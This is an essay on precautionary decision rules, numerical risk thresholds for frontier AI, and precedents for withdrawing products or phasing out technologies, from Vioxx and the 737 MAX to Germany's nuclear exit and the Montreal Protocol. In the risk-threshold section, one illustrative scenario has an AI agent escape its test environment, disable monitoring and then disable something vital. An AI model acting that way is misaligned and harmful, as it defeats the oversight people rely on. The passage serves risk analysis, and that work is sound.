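These limits are of little use if nobody can estimate the chance of an accident. The precautionary principle is meant for such cases. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a mild version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998, from a meeting of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

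Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objected that the strong version forbids both action and inaction. In the earlier example, the strong version would forbid running the ambulance dispatch software, because it misdirects crews, and would also forbid switching it off, because more patients would die waiting. Sunstein thought the principle seems helpful only because people notice some risks and overlook others, such as the side effects of regulation. Sachs (2011) defended the strong version and argued that it could give practical guidance for US chemicals law.

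The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more restricted principle in 2006. It uses a rule called maximin: choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In his example, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, B looks wise. Maximin is a poor rule for most decisions, though, because it can mean giving up a large gain to avoid a trivial loss. Gardiner would therefore use it only under four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets out:

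- nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes;
- the outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Among the AI bans under discussion, a ban on superintelligence fits these conditions best. Superintelligence does not exist, so it has no accident record, and few outcomes are less acceptable than human extinction. People disagree about whether the threat is credible, but the condition about gains is harder to meet. Sunstein points out that Gardiner's principle is trivial if avoiding the catastrophe requires giving up almost nothing, and that eliminating the worst cases from AI would mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". Supporters of a narrow ban can reply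 that people would keep the AI they already have. That reply may satisfy a healthy person in a rich country, but it would not satisfy someone dying of a disease that a more capable system might have cured.

An article in Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology suited to maximin. The argument for maximin works only if the cautious option has no catastrophic outcomes itself. In *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) make this objection about climate policy, where measures against warming may also carry grave risks. A ban on advanced AI could have the same problem if most countries obeyed it while one government secretly kept developing the technology.

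Minimax regret is another cautious rule, and it can disagree with maximin. Suppose a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail, but would certainly harm animals that drink the water. Count the lake's death as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. The worst outcome is −17 with iron and −12 without it, so maximin favours doing nothing. Minimax regret instead compares how much worse each option could turn out than the best choice in hindsight. Adding iron could turn out 5 worse, if it was unnecessary or failed, and doing nothing could turn out 7 worse, if iron would have saved the lake, so minimax regret favours adding iron. Philosophers and economists have defended both rules as precautionary.

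### Two errors and the value of waiting

A regulator can ban a technology that was safe or keep one that was not. Let *q* be the chance that the technology is dangerous, *B* the loss from banning it if it is safe, and *K* the loss from keeping it if it is dangerous. A ban has the lower expected loss when

*q* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *K*).

If banning a safe technology is as bad as keeping a dangerous one, the regulator should ban a technology only if it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If keeping a dangerous technology is 999 times worse, anything more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is dangerous is enough to justify a ban. So a law that always requires proof on the balance of probabilities treats the two errors as equally bad, which is hard to defend when keeping a dangerous technology could kill millions.

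Regulators can act too late or ban a technology wrongly, and both errors happen. They failed to act on early warnings about asbestos, and by the time scientists had established the link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. By contrast, Sunstein remarks that earlier writers' use of genetically modified crops and nuclear power as model cases for maximin now looks "badly out of date". A long record of false alarms would be a reason to lower *q*. The victims of a wrongful ban are also harder to see, because accident reports don't include patients who die for lack of a treatment that nobody was allowed to develop.

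If the regulator can wait and learn, it doesn't have to choose between keeping the technology and banning it forever. Option value is what it gains by keeping a choice open until better information arrives. Suppose a new technology would save 10,000 lives a year for thirty years, after which something better will replace it. There is a 1% chance that it has a hidden fault that would kill 10 million people soon after launch and end its use. Two years of tests would reveal the fault. The expected results are:

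| Choice | Expected lives saved, minus deaths |
|---|---|
| Ban it permanently | 0 |
| Use it now | 197,000 |
| Test for two years, then use it if it passes | 277,200 |

A moratorium is the best option, followed by using the technology now and then by banning it. The two-year delay would cause about 20,000 expected deaths but prevent 100,000. The moratorium is still the best choice with imperfect tests, provided they would catch more than about one such fault in five. But if engineers have no idea how to look for the fault, the delay would only add 20,000 deaths. A moratorium therefore needs a research plan as well as an end date.

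The option value of delaying AI is greatest when the possible accident is irreversible, such as human extinction, and the delay can be ended by repealing a ban. Acemoglu and Lensman found in 2023 that somewhat irreversible harm can make it best to delay adopting a technology like AI. But delay also has irreversible effects, since people will die during it whom AI might have saved.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

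In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) used expected value to ask how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for the benefits of AI. In his first model, each year of AI use raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of extinction. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how the trade-off works.

He estimates that a year of life in the US is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. This multiple rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and another dollar matters less to them. The best time to stop using the AI is when the multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the risk, which here is 10% ÷ 1% = 10.

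In Jones's model, how long to keep using the AI depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists describe with a number called gamma (γ). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so welfare can't rise above a certain ceiling, however rich people become. With γ at 1, it is best to use the AI for forty years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it is best never to start, because 10% yearly growth divided by 2% risk is 5, and a year of life is already worth six years of consumption.

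His second model has a single gamble at the start. Either the AI kills everyone immediately or it is safe forever. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth a year | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The 7.1% for infinite consumption looks surprisingly low. On the model's scale, with γ at 2, a year of life at today's living standard is worth 6 and a year of infinite wealth is worth 7. Going from 6 to 7 would justify a one-in-seven chance of losing the future, or about 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide half of that gain anyway, so the justified risk falls to 7.1%. The parameter γ quantifies much the same idea as Gardiner's condition that people "care little" for extra gains.

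Medical benefits could justify accepting more risk from AI, because longer lives do not lose their value in the way that extra consumption does. Jones supposes that AI could halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100. In a population of 8 billion, that would prevent 40 million deaths a year, 4,000 times as many as the technology at the start of this section. Anyone who expects benefits on that scale can rationally accept a far higher risk than someone who expects better software and cheaper goods. A supporter of a ban could answer that narrower AI might produce much of the medicine without the extinction risk, in which case only the benefits it could not provide would count in favour of the dangerous system.

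Some of the model's results are hard to accept. If Jones gives the future more weight and assumes both infinite consumption and halved mortality, a 91% chance of extinction becomes acceptable when γ is 2. The result depends partly on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that a model reflecting their view could produce lower cut-offs.

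The model also leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a forum post that extends the model, reported after an August 2025 correction to its code that some pause was optimal under certain assumptions. Jones's cut-offs are therefore more useful for judging a permanent ban than a moratorium.

### Numerical limits for frontier AI

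To apply any of these rules to frontier AI, a regulator or developer would have to decide what level of risk is too high. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) discusses how AI companies could do this, drawing on other industries. A risk threshold sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Companies had mostly set capability thresholds instead, which depend on what a model can do, such as copying itself to another computer without help. A third kind, the compute threshold, depends on how much computing power went into training the model.

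A company could compare its risk estimate directly with the risk threshold before releasing a model, or use the threshold indirectly to decide which capabilities should require stronger safeguards. Indirect use needs less precision at release, but a capability threshold set without any risk estimate is somewhat arbitrary.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers still most often define acceptable risk through capability thresholds, while researchers have recently recommended numerical risk tiers and models of specific accident scenarios. There is not yet an AI equivalent of HSE's 1 in 5,000 figure.

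Risk estimates from scenario models are difficult to trust because errors in each step multiply. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 10 chance that an agent leaves its test environment during the year, a 1 in 20 chance that nobody notices in time, and a 1 in 50 chance that it then disables something vital. The combined risk is 1 in 10,000. If each estimate is too low by a factor of three, the true figure is about 1 in 370. The risk could be higher still if the failures are connected, for example because the agent that escapes has also disabled the monitoring. Accident counts can eventually correct such estimates for common failures, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened.

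Many developers avoid setting an absolute limit on risk and instead look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that they use different baselines, so their results are hard to compare. The choice of baseline can also hide a growing danger. If each new model is 10% riskier than the riskiest one already on sale, the risk after ten releases is about 2.6 times what it was, even though each release added only a little compared with its baseline. A limit on total risk would prevent this, but someone would have to keep track of the total, and no single developer has much reason to do so.

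## When have regulators withdrawn a product already in use?

There is no agreed numerical limit for AI accidents, but US regulators have taken drugs, medical devices, chemicals and aircraft out of use without such a limit. The laws they enforce refer to "unreasonable" risk, or to a drug that is "not shown to be safe". The amount of evidence required became clear only when regulators applied these standards to particular products, and sometimes only after a company sued.

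### Drugs: Vioxx and Tysabri

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a drug before a company can sell it in the US, and *Title 21* of the U.S. Code lists the grounds for withdrawing that approval. The FDA can withdraw approval if it finds that a drug is unsafe in its approved use, or that new evidence, combined with the old, leaves it "not shown to be safe". The second ground is much easier to meet, because the FDA only has to show that the maker's earlier proof of safety is no longer sufficient. It can also withdraw approval if there isn't substantial evidence that the drug works, or if the maker put a false statement in the application.

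A company that contests a withdrawal at a hearing must prove that its drug is safe (FindLaw, *Purpose; oral and written testimony; burden of proof*), but FDA must still explain why its new evidence matters. Environmental Law Reporter (1974) describes a case in which FDA acted against DES, a drug given to livestock, after a new test found residues of it. The court faulted FDA for not properly investigating whether the residues were relevant to safety.

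In an emergency, the US health secretary can suspend a drug's approval before holding a hearing. The secretary can't delegate this power, and must reinstate the drug on finding "that the facts so require", which is a vague condition. Under the eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*, FDA can also act less formally by telling a company that a problem is serious and asking it to give up its hearing and remove the drug voluntarily. The makers of Vioxx and Tysabri stopped sales without a formal withdrawal order.

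Vioxx (rofecoxib) was a painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older drugs. The first warning came in 2000 from a trial called VIGOR, in which patients on a high dose had more heart attacks and other cardiovascular events than patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. This meant either that Vioxx harmed the heart or that naproxen protected it, and Vioxx's maker, Merck, preferred the second explanation. *Failing the Public Health* (Topol 2004) accused the company of sponsoring countless medical education events to promote that explanation. In 2002 the FDA had the trial's findings added to the label, and sales continued.

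A trial comparing Vioxx with a placebo could settle the question, and Merck was already running one to see whether the drug prevented bowel polyps. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) reported the results in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*. They randomly assigned 1,287 patients to 25 mg of Vioxx a day and 1,299 to a placebo, for a planned three years. The patients, their doctors and the outside committee that reviewed every suspected blood-clot event did not know who was taking Vioxx.

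The committee confirmed heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events in 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years of follow-up, so Vioxx had almost doubled the risk (ratio 1.92, 95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11), although ten patients died in each group. The trial's safety board recommended stopping, and on 30 September 2004 Merck ended the trial two months early and took Vioxx off the market.

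The difference was about seven extra events for every 1,000 patients treated for a year. A doctor could hardly have noticed it, because the patients were 59 on average and some people of that age have heart attacks anyway. Event rates in the two groups were similar for the first 18 months. The researchers found that pattern only when they looked back at the data, so it may be partly chance, but a trial half as long might well have shown no added risk. In February 2005, an FDA advisory panel voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market, but Merck never resumed sales.

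Tysabri (natalizumab), a treatment for multiple sclerosis, came off the market on far less evidence. FDA approved it in November 2004 on one year of data. It reduced relapses by about 68% compared with a placebo, according to Temple (2014) in *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk*. Within months, two trial patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables people. The maker, Biogen Idec, suspended all use on 28 February 2005, as NEJM Clinician reported, and FDA halted the trials. A third case was found in a patient with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder.

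Two cases of PML were enough because doctors had never associated the disease with multiple sclerosis. With Vioxx, 46 clotting events meant little until someone compared them with a placebo group. Rare and distinctive accidents are much easier to blame on a product than an increase in common ones.

Nobody knew how the risk would change with longer use. About 7,000 people had received at least one dose of Tysabri, but few had taken it for more than two years, and both of the multiple sclerosis patients who developed PML were among those few. Biogen Idec re-examined the trial patients and found no further cases, and a second year of data confirmed the benefit. In March 2006 an FDA advisory committee heard from patients who wanted the drug back even though they knew it could kill them, and the committee voted unanimously for its return.

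Sales of Tysabri resumed in June 2006 under conditions set out in FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*. Only registered doctors and infusion centres could give the drug, only to enrolled patients, and generally only when other treatments had failed. Patients needed a brain scan before treatment and regular check-ups, and couldn't combine Tysabri with other drugs that alter the immune system. According to Jones and Katz's *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, staff also had to complete a checklist before each infusion, and if they didn't return it, the company generally sent no more of the drug for that patient.

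An FDA official called this "one of the very rare cases" of a withdrawn drug returning, FDAnews reported, and the agency acknowledged that more patients would die. By September 2013 there had been 401 cases of PML. Because the programme counted patients as well as infections, FDA could work out who was most at risk. Among patients with antibodies to the virus that causes PML, Temple puts the risk below 1 in 1,000 in the first two years for those who had never taken immune-suppressing drugs. For those who had, it reached 13 in 1,000 in the third and fourth years. Jones and Katz, who worked at FDA, ended their account of the programme by asking "Does it really help?" The programme clearly helped FDA measure the risk, but it is harder to say whether it prevented many infections, because no comparable group took the drug without it.

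### Medical devices: powdered gloves and electric shocks

To ban a medical device, FDA must find that it involves "substantial deception" or "an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury", and that new labelling can't correct the problem. FDA has to make the case for banning a device from the available data, whereas a drug maker has to defend its drug. MedTech Dive notes that FDA usually tries a label change, a prominent warning or a recall instead. FDA had not banned a device for 33 years before it banned powdered gloves in 2016, according to AORN's *In Rare Move, FDA Bans Powdered Gloves*.

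FDA's *Banned Devices; Powdered Surgeon's Gloves, Powdered Patient Examination Gloves* (2016) banned medical gloves that manufacturers had powdered to make them easier to pull on. The agency concluded that the powder could inflame the airways, help make people allergic to latex, and cause internal tissues to stick together after surgery. It called the benefits of easier use and added comfort "nominal". Unpowdered gloves offered the same protection and dexterity, so FDA expected the ban to cost society nothing and to produce net benefits of up to $26.8–31.8 million a year.

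Some commenters on the proposed ban said that unpowdered gloves tear more easily. FDA replied that one study had found such a difference in vinyl gloves, but that the glove brand or the wearer's fingernail length might explain it. The ban covered gloves that hospitals had already bought. It left out powdered radiography gloves, because none seemed to be on sale and FDA therefore had no evidence about them. It also left out powder on condoms, which had not shown the same risks.

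The consumer group Public Citizen petitioned for a ban on powdered gloves in 1998. The year before, the FDA had worried that a ban would make good gloves scarce. Over the next two decades, the harm stayed much the same while unpowdered gloves became easy to buy, which suggests that the ban became possible more because substitutes were available than because of any new discovery.

FDA banned electrical stimulation devices even though few people used them. The devices give people with disabilities an electric shock when they hurt themselves or become aggressive. FDA knew of only one institution that used them, the Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts, and estimated that about 50 people had treatment plans that included them, according to RAPS's *FDA tries again to ban electroshock devices*. The harms included pain, burns, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder.

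An expert panel recommended in 2014 that FDA ban electrical stimulation devices for self-injury and aggression. FDA proposed a ban in 2016 and issued it in 2020 (*Banned Devices; Electrical Stimulation Devices for Self-Injurious or Aggressive Behavior*). One reason was that better treatments had become available, according to FDAnews' *FDA Bans Electrical Stimulation Devices for Aggression and Self-Harm*. The centre using the devices sued, and in 2021 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the ban. FDA had banned the devices for one purpose while leaving similar devices legal for others, such as helping people stop smoking. The court held that this interfered with doctors' freedom to choose how to use a legal device, which Congress had forbidden.

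The judges struck down the ban because FDA had no power to ban a particular use of a product, not because they found the shocks safe. Congress changed the law in December 2022 to allow such bans, and FDA proposed the ban again in 2024. ACL, a US disability agency, reported that new information had not changed FDA's view of the risks. Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026) reported that a final rule was on FDA's agenda for May 2026. FDA missed that date, according to *FDA Misses Deadline to Ban Electric Shock Devices for Children With Autism* in the advocacy newsletter tdefender, which cited the news site STAT. The centre was still using the devices twelve years after the panel's advice.

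### Asbestos and the least burdensome measure

Asbestos is a group of heat-resistant mineral fibres that cause lung cancer and other fatal diseases. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced in 1979 that it was considering a ban, and in 1989 it issued a rule to phase out almost all manufacture, import and sale of asbestos products by 1996. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, EPA could respond to a chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk" with measures ranging from warning labels to a total ban, but it had to choose the "least burdensome" one that gave adequate protection.

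Asbestos companies sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the rule. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous but objected that EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing and had not properly examined the measures in between. They said EPA should have started with the mildest measure, estimated the costs and benefits of each, and chosen a ban only if nothing milder was adequate.

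This requirement can greatly change the result. EPA expected its ban on asbestos pipe to save three lives over thirteen years at a cost of $128–227 million, or $43–76 million per life. Suppose a rule about how workers cut the pipe would have saved two of those lives for $15 million. The ban would then have cost an extra $113–212 million to save one more person.

The court also faulted EPA for not examining the dangers of substitutes. Builders might replace asbestos pipe with plastic pipe made from vinyl chloride, which also causes cancer, and cars with other brake linings might stop less reliably. These concerns are reasonable, but if a regulator must address them for every product and every possible measure, a company can nearly always point to an option that nobody studied. EPA did not ban another existing chemical under that part of the law for more than 25 years.

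In 2016, Congress removed the requirement that EPA choose the least burdensome regulation. EPA can no longer consider costs when deciding whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable. If it finds that the risk is unreasonable, it must regulate the chemical enough to eliminate the unreasonable risk. EPA must still consider costs when choosing how to regulate, and before banning a chemical, it must also consider whether workable substitutes will be available when the ban takes effect.

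In March 2024, EPA used the new law to ban chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that companies still imported into the US. The main users were chlorine plants, which had asbestos parts in their production equipment. EPA stopped imports for this purpose almost immediately but gave the plants at least five years to switch to another technology, and up to twelve for a company that had to convert three of them. Sellers of asbestos car brakes had six months to stop selling them. The rule phases out new use but doesn't require anyone to remove asbestos from existing buildings.

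Industry groups challenged the chrysotile rule in the Fifth Circuit, the same court that had overturned the 1989 ban. In June 2025 EPA told the court that it would reconsider the rule, but in July it dropped that plan. The rule remained in force, and the lawsuit was still pending.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and killed 189 people. The plane had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On this flight the sensor gave false readings, and the software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

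The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not ground the plane. In November it ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how to respond, while Boeing worked on new software. An FAA analysis from that period, which a congressional committee later published, estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, roughly one every two or three years. The FAA judged that the instructions would keep the risk acceptable until the software was ready. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, less than five months after the first accident, killing 157 people.

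China grounded its 737 MAX planes the next day, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) followed on 12 March. The FAA said that day that it had found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" and that no other authority had given it data that would justify doing so. On 13 March Canada grounded the plane, citing satellite data that showed similar flight paths before the two crashes. The FAA did the same hours later, after receiving the refined satellite data and evidence from the wreckage.

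The regulators disagreed mainly about what to do before investigators knew the cause. EASA grounded the plane because it could not rule out that the two accidents had similar causes, while the FAA waited for evidence that they did. Critics also blamed the FAA's closeness to Boeing, whose employees did much of the work of certifying the plane, and this may well have contributed. Still, China was among the countries that grounded the plane early, even though its airlines had about 96 of them, more than US airlines did.

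Suspicion was a good enough reason for the FAA to stop 737 MAX flights for a few days. The agency already knew the plane had a dangerous fault, a grounding is easy to reverse, and passengers can usually fly on another plane in the meantime. Still, it would be unfair to judge the FAA only by how the investigation turned out, since two similar-looking crashes can have different causes.

After the grounding, Boeing had to show that the plane was safe. The FAA lifted its order in November 2020, after twenty months. It required new software that compares two sensors, activates only once per event and can't overpower the pilots. Airlines also had to change some wiring, train pilots in a simulator and test-fly each stored plane. EASA did its own review and approved the plane's return two months later. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

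### What the withdrawals have in common

| Case | Legal test | Trigger | Burden of proof | First warning to action | Return condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx, 2004 | Drug unsafe or not shown to be safe (never formally applied) | Placebo trial found nearly double the risk of clotting events | Maker, if it had contested a withdrawal | Over 4 years | FDA's agreement; Merck never resumed sales |
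| Tysabri, 2005 | Same as for Vioxx | Two cases of a rare brain infection | Maker | Weeks | No hidden cases, confirmed benefit, restricted use |
| Powdered gloves, 2016 | Unreasonable and substantial risk that labelling can't correct | Review of harms and substitutes | FDA | About 19 years from the 1998 petition | None |
| Shock devices, 2020 | Same as for gloves | Expert panel and review of harms | FDA | 6 years from the panel's advice; court struck the ban down in 2021 | None |
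| Asbestos, 1989 | Unreasonable risk and least burdensome measure | Review of cancer risk | EPA | 10 years from the 1979 notice; court overturned most of it in 1991 | None |
| Chrysotile asbestos, 2024 | Unreasonable risk, judged without regard to cost | Risk evaluation in 2020 | EPA | 45 years from the 1979 notice | None, though EPA can grant temporary exemptions |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Emergency affecting air safety | Evidence linking two crashes | FAA to ground it, Boeing to return it | Under 5 months from the first crash, 3 days from the second | New software, pilot training, checks on each plane |

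The availability of substitutes influenced nearly all of these decisions. FDA banned powdered gloves when hospitals could easily buy other kinds, and let Tysabri return when patients had few alternatives. Temple expected fewer people to need Tysabri once newer drugs became available, so its risk could become unacceptable even if the drug stayed the same. The timing of a withdrawal also matters, as the long deadlines for chlorine plants show.

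Knowing how a product causes harm helped regulators decide what to ban, but products were also taken out of use without that knowledge. Merck withdrew Vioxx because of a difference in outcomes between two groups of patients, while researchers still had several possible explanations for it. EASA grounded the 737 MAX before anyone had established why the second plane crashed. Understanding the cause mattered more for returning a product to use. Boeing could redesign MCAS because investigators knew what it had done, and doctors could identify the patients most at risk from Tysabri because they knew which virus caused PML. An AI developer that can't explain an accident would have trouble meeting a similar condition for returning its model to use, even if the evidence for suspending it was no stronger than in these cases.

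Regulators often tried milder measures before withdrawing a product. Vioxx got a new label and 737 MAX pilots got new instructions, but people were still hurt. Harm that continues after such a measure is stronger evidence for withdrawal than the original accident, because it shows that a plausible remedy didn't work. But the law doesn't always require regulators to test every remedy first. FDA banned powdered gloves after concluding that no label could remove the risk, since a patient in surgery can't act on a warning on the surgeon's box of gloves.

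## When have governments phased out or paused a whole technology?

Giving up a whole technology is harder than giving up one version of it, such as powdered gloves, which a hospital can replace with another kind the same week. Every version goes at once, and the replacement may come from a different industry. Even so, Germany closed all its nuclear power plants, and almost every country stopped making the chemicals that did the most damage to the ozone layer. There have also been two well-known pauses in biology research, one before any accident and one after several small ones.

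### Germany's exit from nuclear power

German governments decided to phase out nuclear power, backed away from that decision, and then made it again. In 2000 a government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the power companies to limit the working lives of their plants. A 2002 law banned new plants and capped the electricity each existing plant could still produce, based on a life of about 32 years. A study from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, put the end date under that law at 2022. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the plants' lives, moving the end date to 2038.

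The Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011. Within days, Angela Merkel's government ordered Germany's seven oldest nuclear reactors to shut down for three months. That summer, parliament permanently closed those seven and an eighth that was already out of service, and set closing dates for the other nine, the last at the end of 2022.

Nothing at a German reactor had prompted the decision, so the government needed another reason for it. Merkel gave the Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply eight weeks to examine the ethics of the question. Its seventeen members included a cardinal, a bishop and a trade-union leader. In its report, *Germany's energy transition* (2011), the commission conceded that the risks of nuclear energy had not changed since Fukushima, only people's perception of them. It said perceptions had changed because the accident had happened in a technically advanced country,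 nobody could say weeks later how far the damage would reach, and the tsunami was larger than anything the reactors' designers had planned for.

Besides affecting how people perceived nuclear risk, Fukushima was a good reason to trust the risk estimates for German reactors less, even though the reactors themselves had not changed. If engineers calculate a reactor's risk on the assumption that no wave will exceed a certain height, their figure leaves out the danger from higher waves. German reactors do not face tsunamis, but their risk estimates also depended on assumptions about what could go wrong.

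The commission's members could not agree on how to judge a possible catastrophe. Some rejected nuclear power categorically. They argued that engineers make roads safer by learning from crashes, but that nobody can learn about reactor disasters that way, and that nobody has the right to impose such a disaster on others. Other members replied that no source of energy is free of risk, so the only sensible course is to compare them all. Both sides agreed, however, that reason doesn't oblige anyone to decide by expected value. They also agreed that each plant should close as soon as something less risky could replace it, and thought that Germany could complete the phase-out within ten years. They wanted yearly checks on progress and a fixed schedule so that companies could plan investments.

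This compromise rested on the claim that less risky replacements were available. The commission had warned that Germany could not simply burn more fossil fuel or buy nuclear electricity from its neighbours. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. It found that coal and net imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, and put the cost to society at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. According to emLab's *Out of phase*, a summary of the research, the effects lasted through 2019 and remained after the economists allowed for faster investment in renewable energy.

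As a rough break-even calculation, suppose a severe accident would cost €400 billion, more than twice the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima. To justify their cost of €3–8 billion a year, the closures would have to lower the yearly chance of such an accident by 0.75 to 2 percentage points. The world had two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl and Fukushima in roughly 15,000 reactor-years, which implies a yearly risk of about 0.13% for ten reactors. The closures would therefore break even only if the German plants were six to fifteen times as dangerous as average. Someone who gives catastrophes extra weight, as the commission thought reasonable, could still defend the closures, but the extra weight would have to be large.

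Estimates of the deaths caused by Germany's nuclear phase-out vary. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* took its figure from Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha's 2019 working paper, an earlier draft that put the total cost at about $12 billion a year. The published range is lower, so 1,100 deaths a year is not the final result. WePlanet, a campaign group that supports nuclear power, estimates in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) that there had been 24,000 premature deaths by March 2026, or about 1,600 a year over fifteen years.

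Critics can question the comparison behind such estimates. Germany had been preparing to close its reactors since 2002, and Matthes (2012) described the 2011 law in *Exit economics* as only a slight acceleration of the original schedule. He argued that this preparation helps explain why electricity prices rose less than some models had predicted when 40% of nuclear capacity closed in 2011. Measured against the 2002 law, the 2011 decision cost much less than abandoning nuclear power as a whole. Supporters of the exit also say that it created the political will to build wind and solar power, which is hard to test with data from power plants. Germany could also have closed its coal plants first, but in 2020 it set a final date of 2038 for those.

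These objections reduce the estimated cost of the 2011 decision, but none shows that coal was safer than the reactors it replaced. For several years, the commission's own condition for closing a plant was probably not met, at least if "less risky" takes into account the health effects of coal smoke.

Germany's policy reversals were also expensive. Its constitutional court ruled in 2016 that power companies deserved some compensation, partly because they had relied on the 2010 extension when investing, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four of them about €2.4 billion. After Russia invaded Ukraine and cut gas supplies, Germany delayed closing its last three reactors by only three and a half months, until 15 April 2023.

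### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they are stable and hardly poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that this stability also made them dangerous. CFCs last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

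When 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had good laboratory evidence for the chemistry by which CFCs destroy ozone but had not settled how much damage was happening. In 1985, British researchers had reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that existing models had not predicted. Some scientists blamed CFCs, and others blamed air currents or the solar cycle. Research aircraft were flying into the ozone hole while diplomats were finishing the treaty. The flights found high levels of reactive chlorine where ozone was low, but the team announced this only after the signing.

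The Montreal Protocol's first measures were modest. Industrial countries had to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from 1993 and 50% from 1998. Developing countries with low use got ten more years. The treaty also required regular scientific reviews, and it let a large majority of members speed up the cuts for chemicals it already covered without negotiating a new treaty. As the evidence grew stronger, members agreed in 1990 to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. They also set up a fund to help poorer countries phase out CFCs, which those countries had to do by 2010.

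The Montreal Protocol offers a useful way to act on incomplete evidence. In 1987 nobody could show that a total ban on CFCs was necessary, but a freeze and a 50% cut were easier to justify, and the treaty's reviews made it likely that governments would tighten or relax these limits for good reasons. This approach worked partly because ozone loss is gradual, and it would be little help against an accident that happens all at once.

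Members could ask for an exemption if a use was necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and had no acceptable alternative that was technically and economically feasible. They also had to show that existing stocks could not meet the need. The main exemption was for asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to push the medicine into the lungs. Companies took many years to develop another propellant and test it on patients. In the United States, CFC inhalers with albuterol, a common asthma drug, were sold until the end of 2008. The last CFC inhalers for other drugs were sold until the end of 2013, eighteen years after production for most other uses stopped.

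Trade rules discouraged countries from staying outside the Montreal Protocol. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members and later had to stop selling to them. They also restricted trade in products that contained CFCs. A country that refused to join would therefore lose both suppliers and customers. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the treaty.

Substitutes mattered as much as the treaty's design, although many were not ready in 1987. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had largely stopped looking for alternatives around 1980, when new regulation began to look unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have some within about five years if regulation made them worth selling. The treaty created a market for substitutes, and the companies that lost their CFC sales could sell these instead. One family of replacements turned out to warm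 the climate strongly, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those as well.

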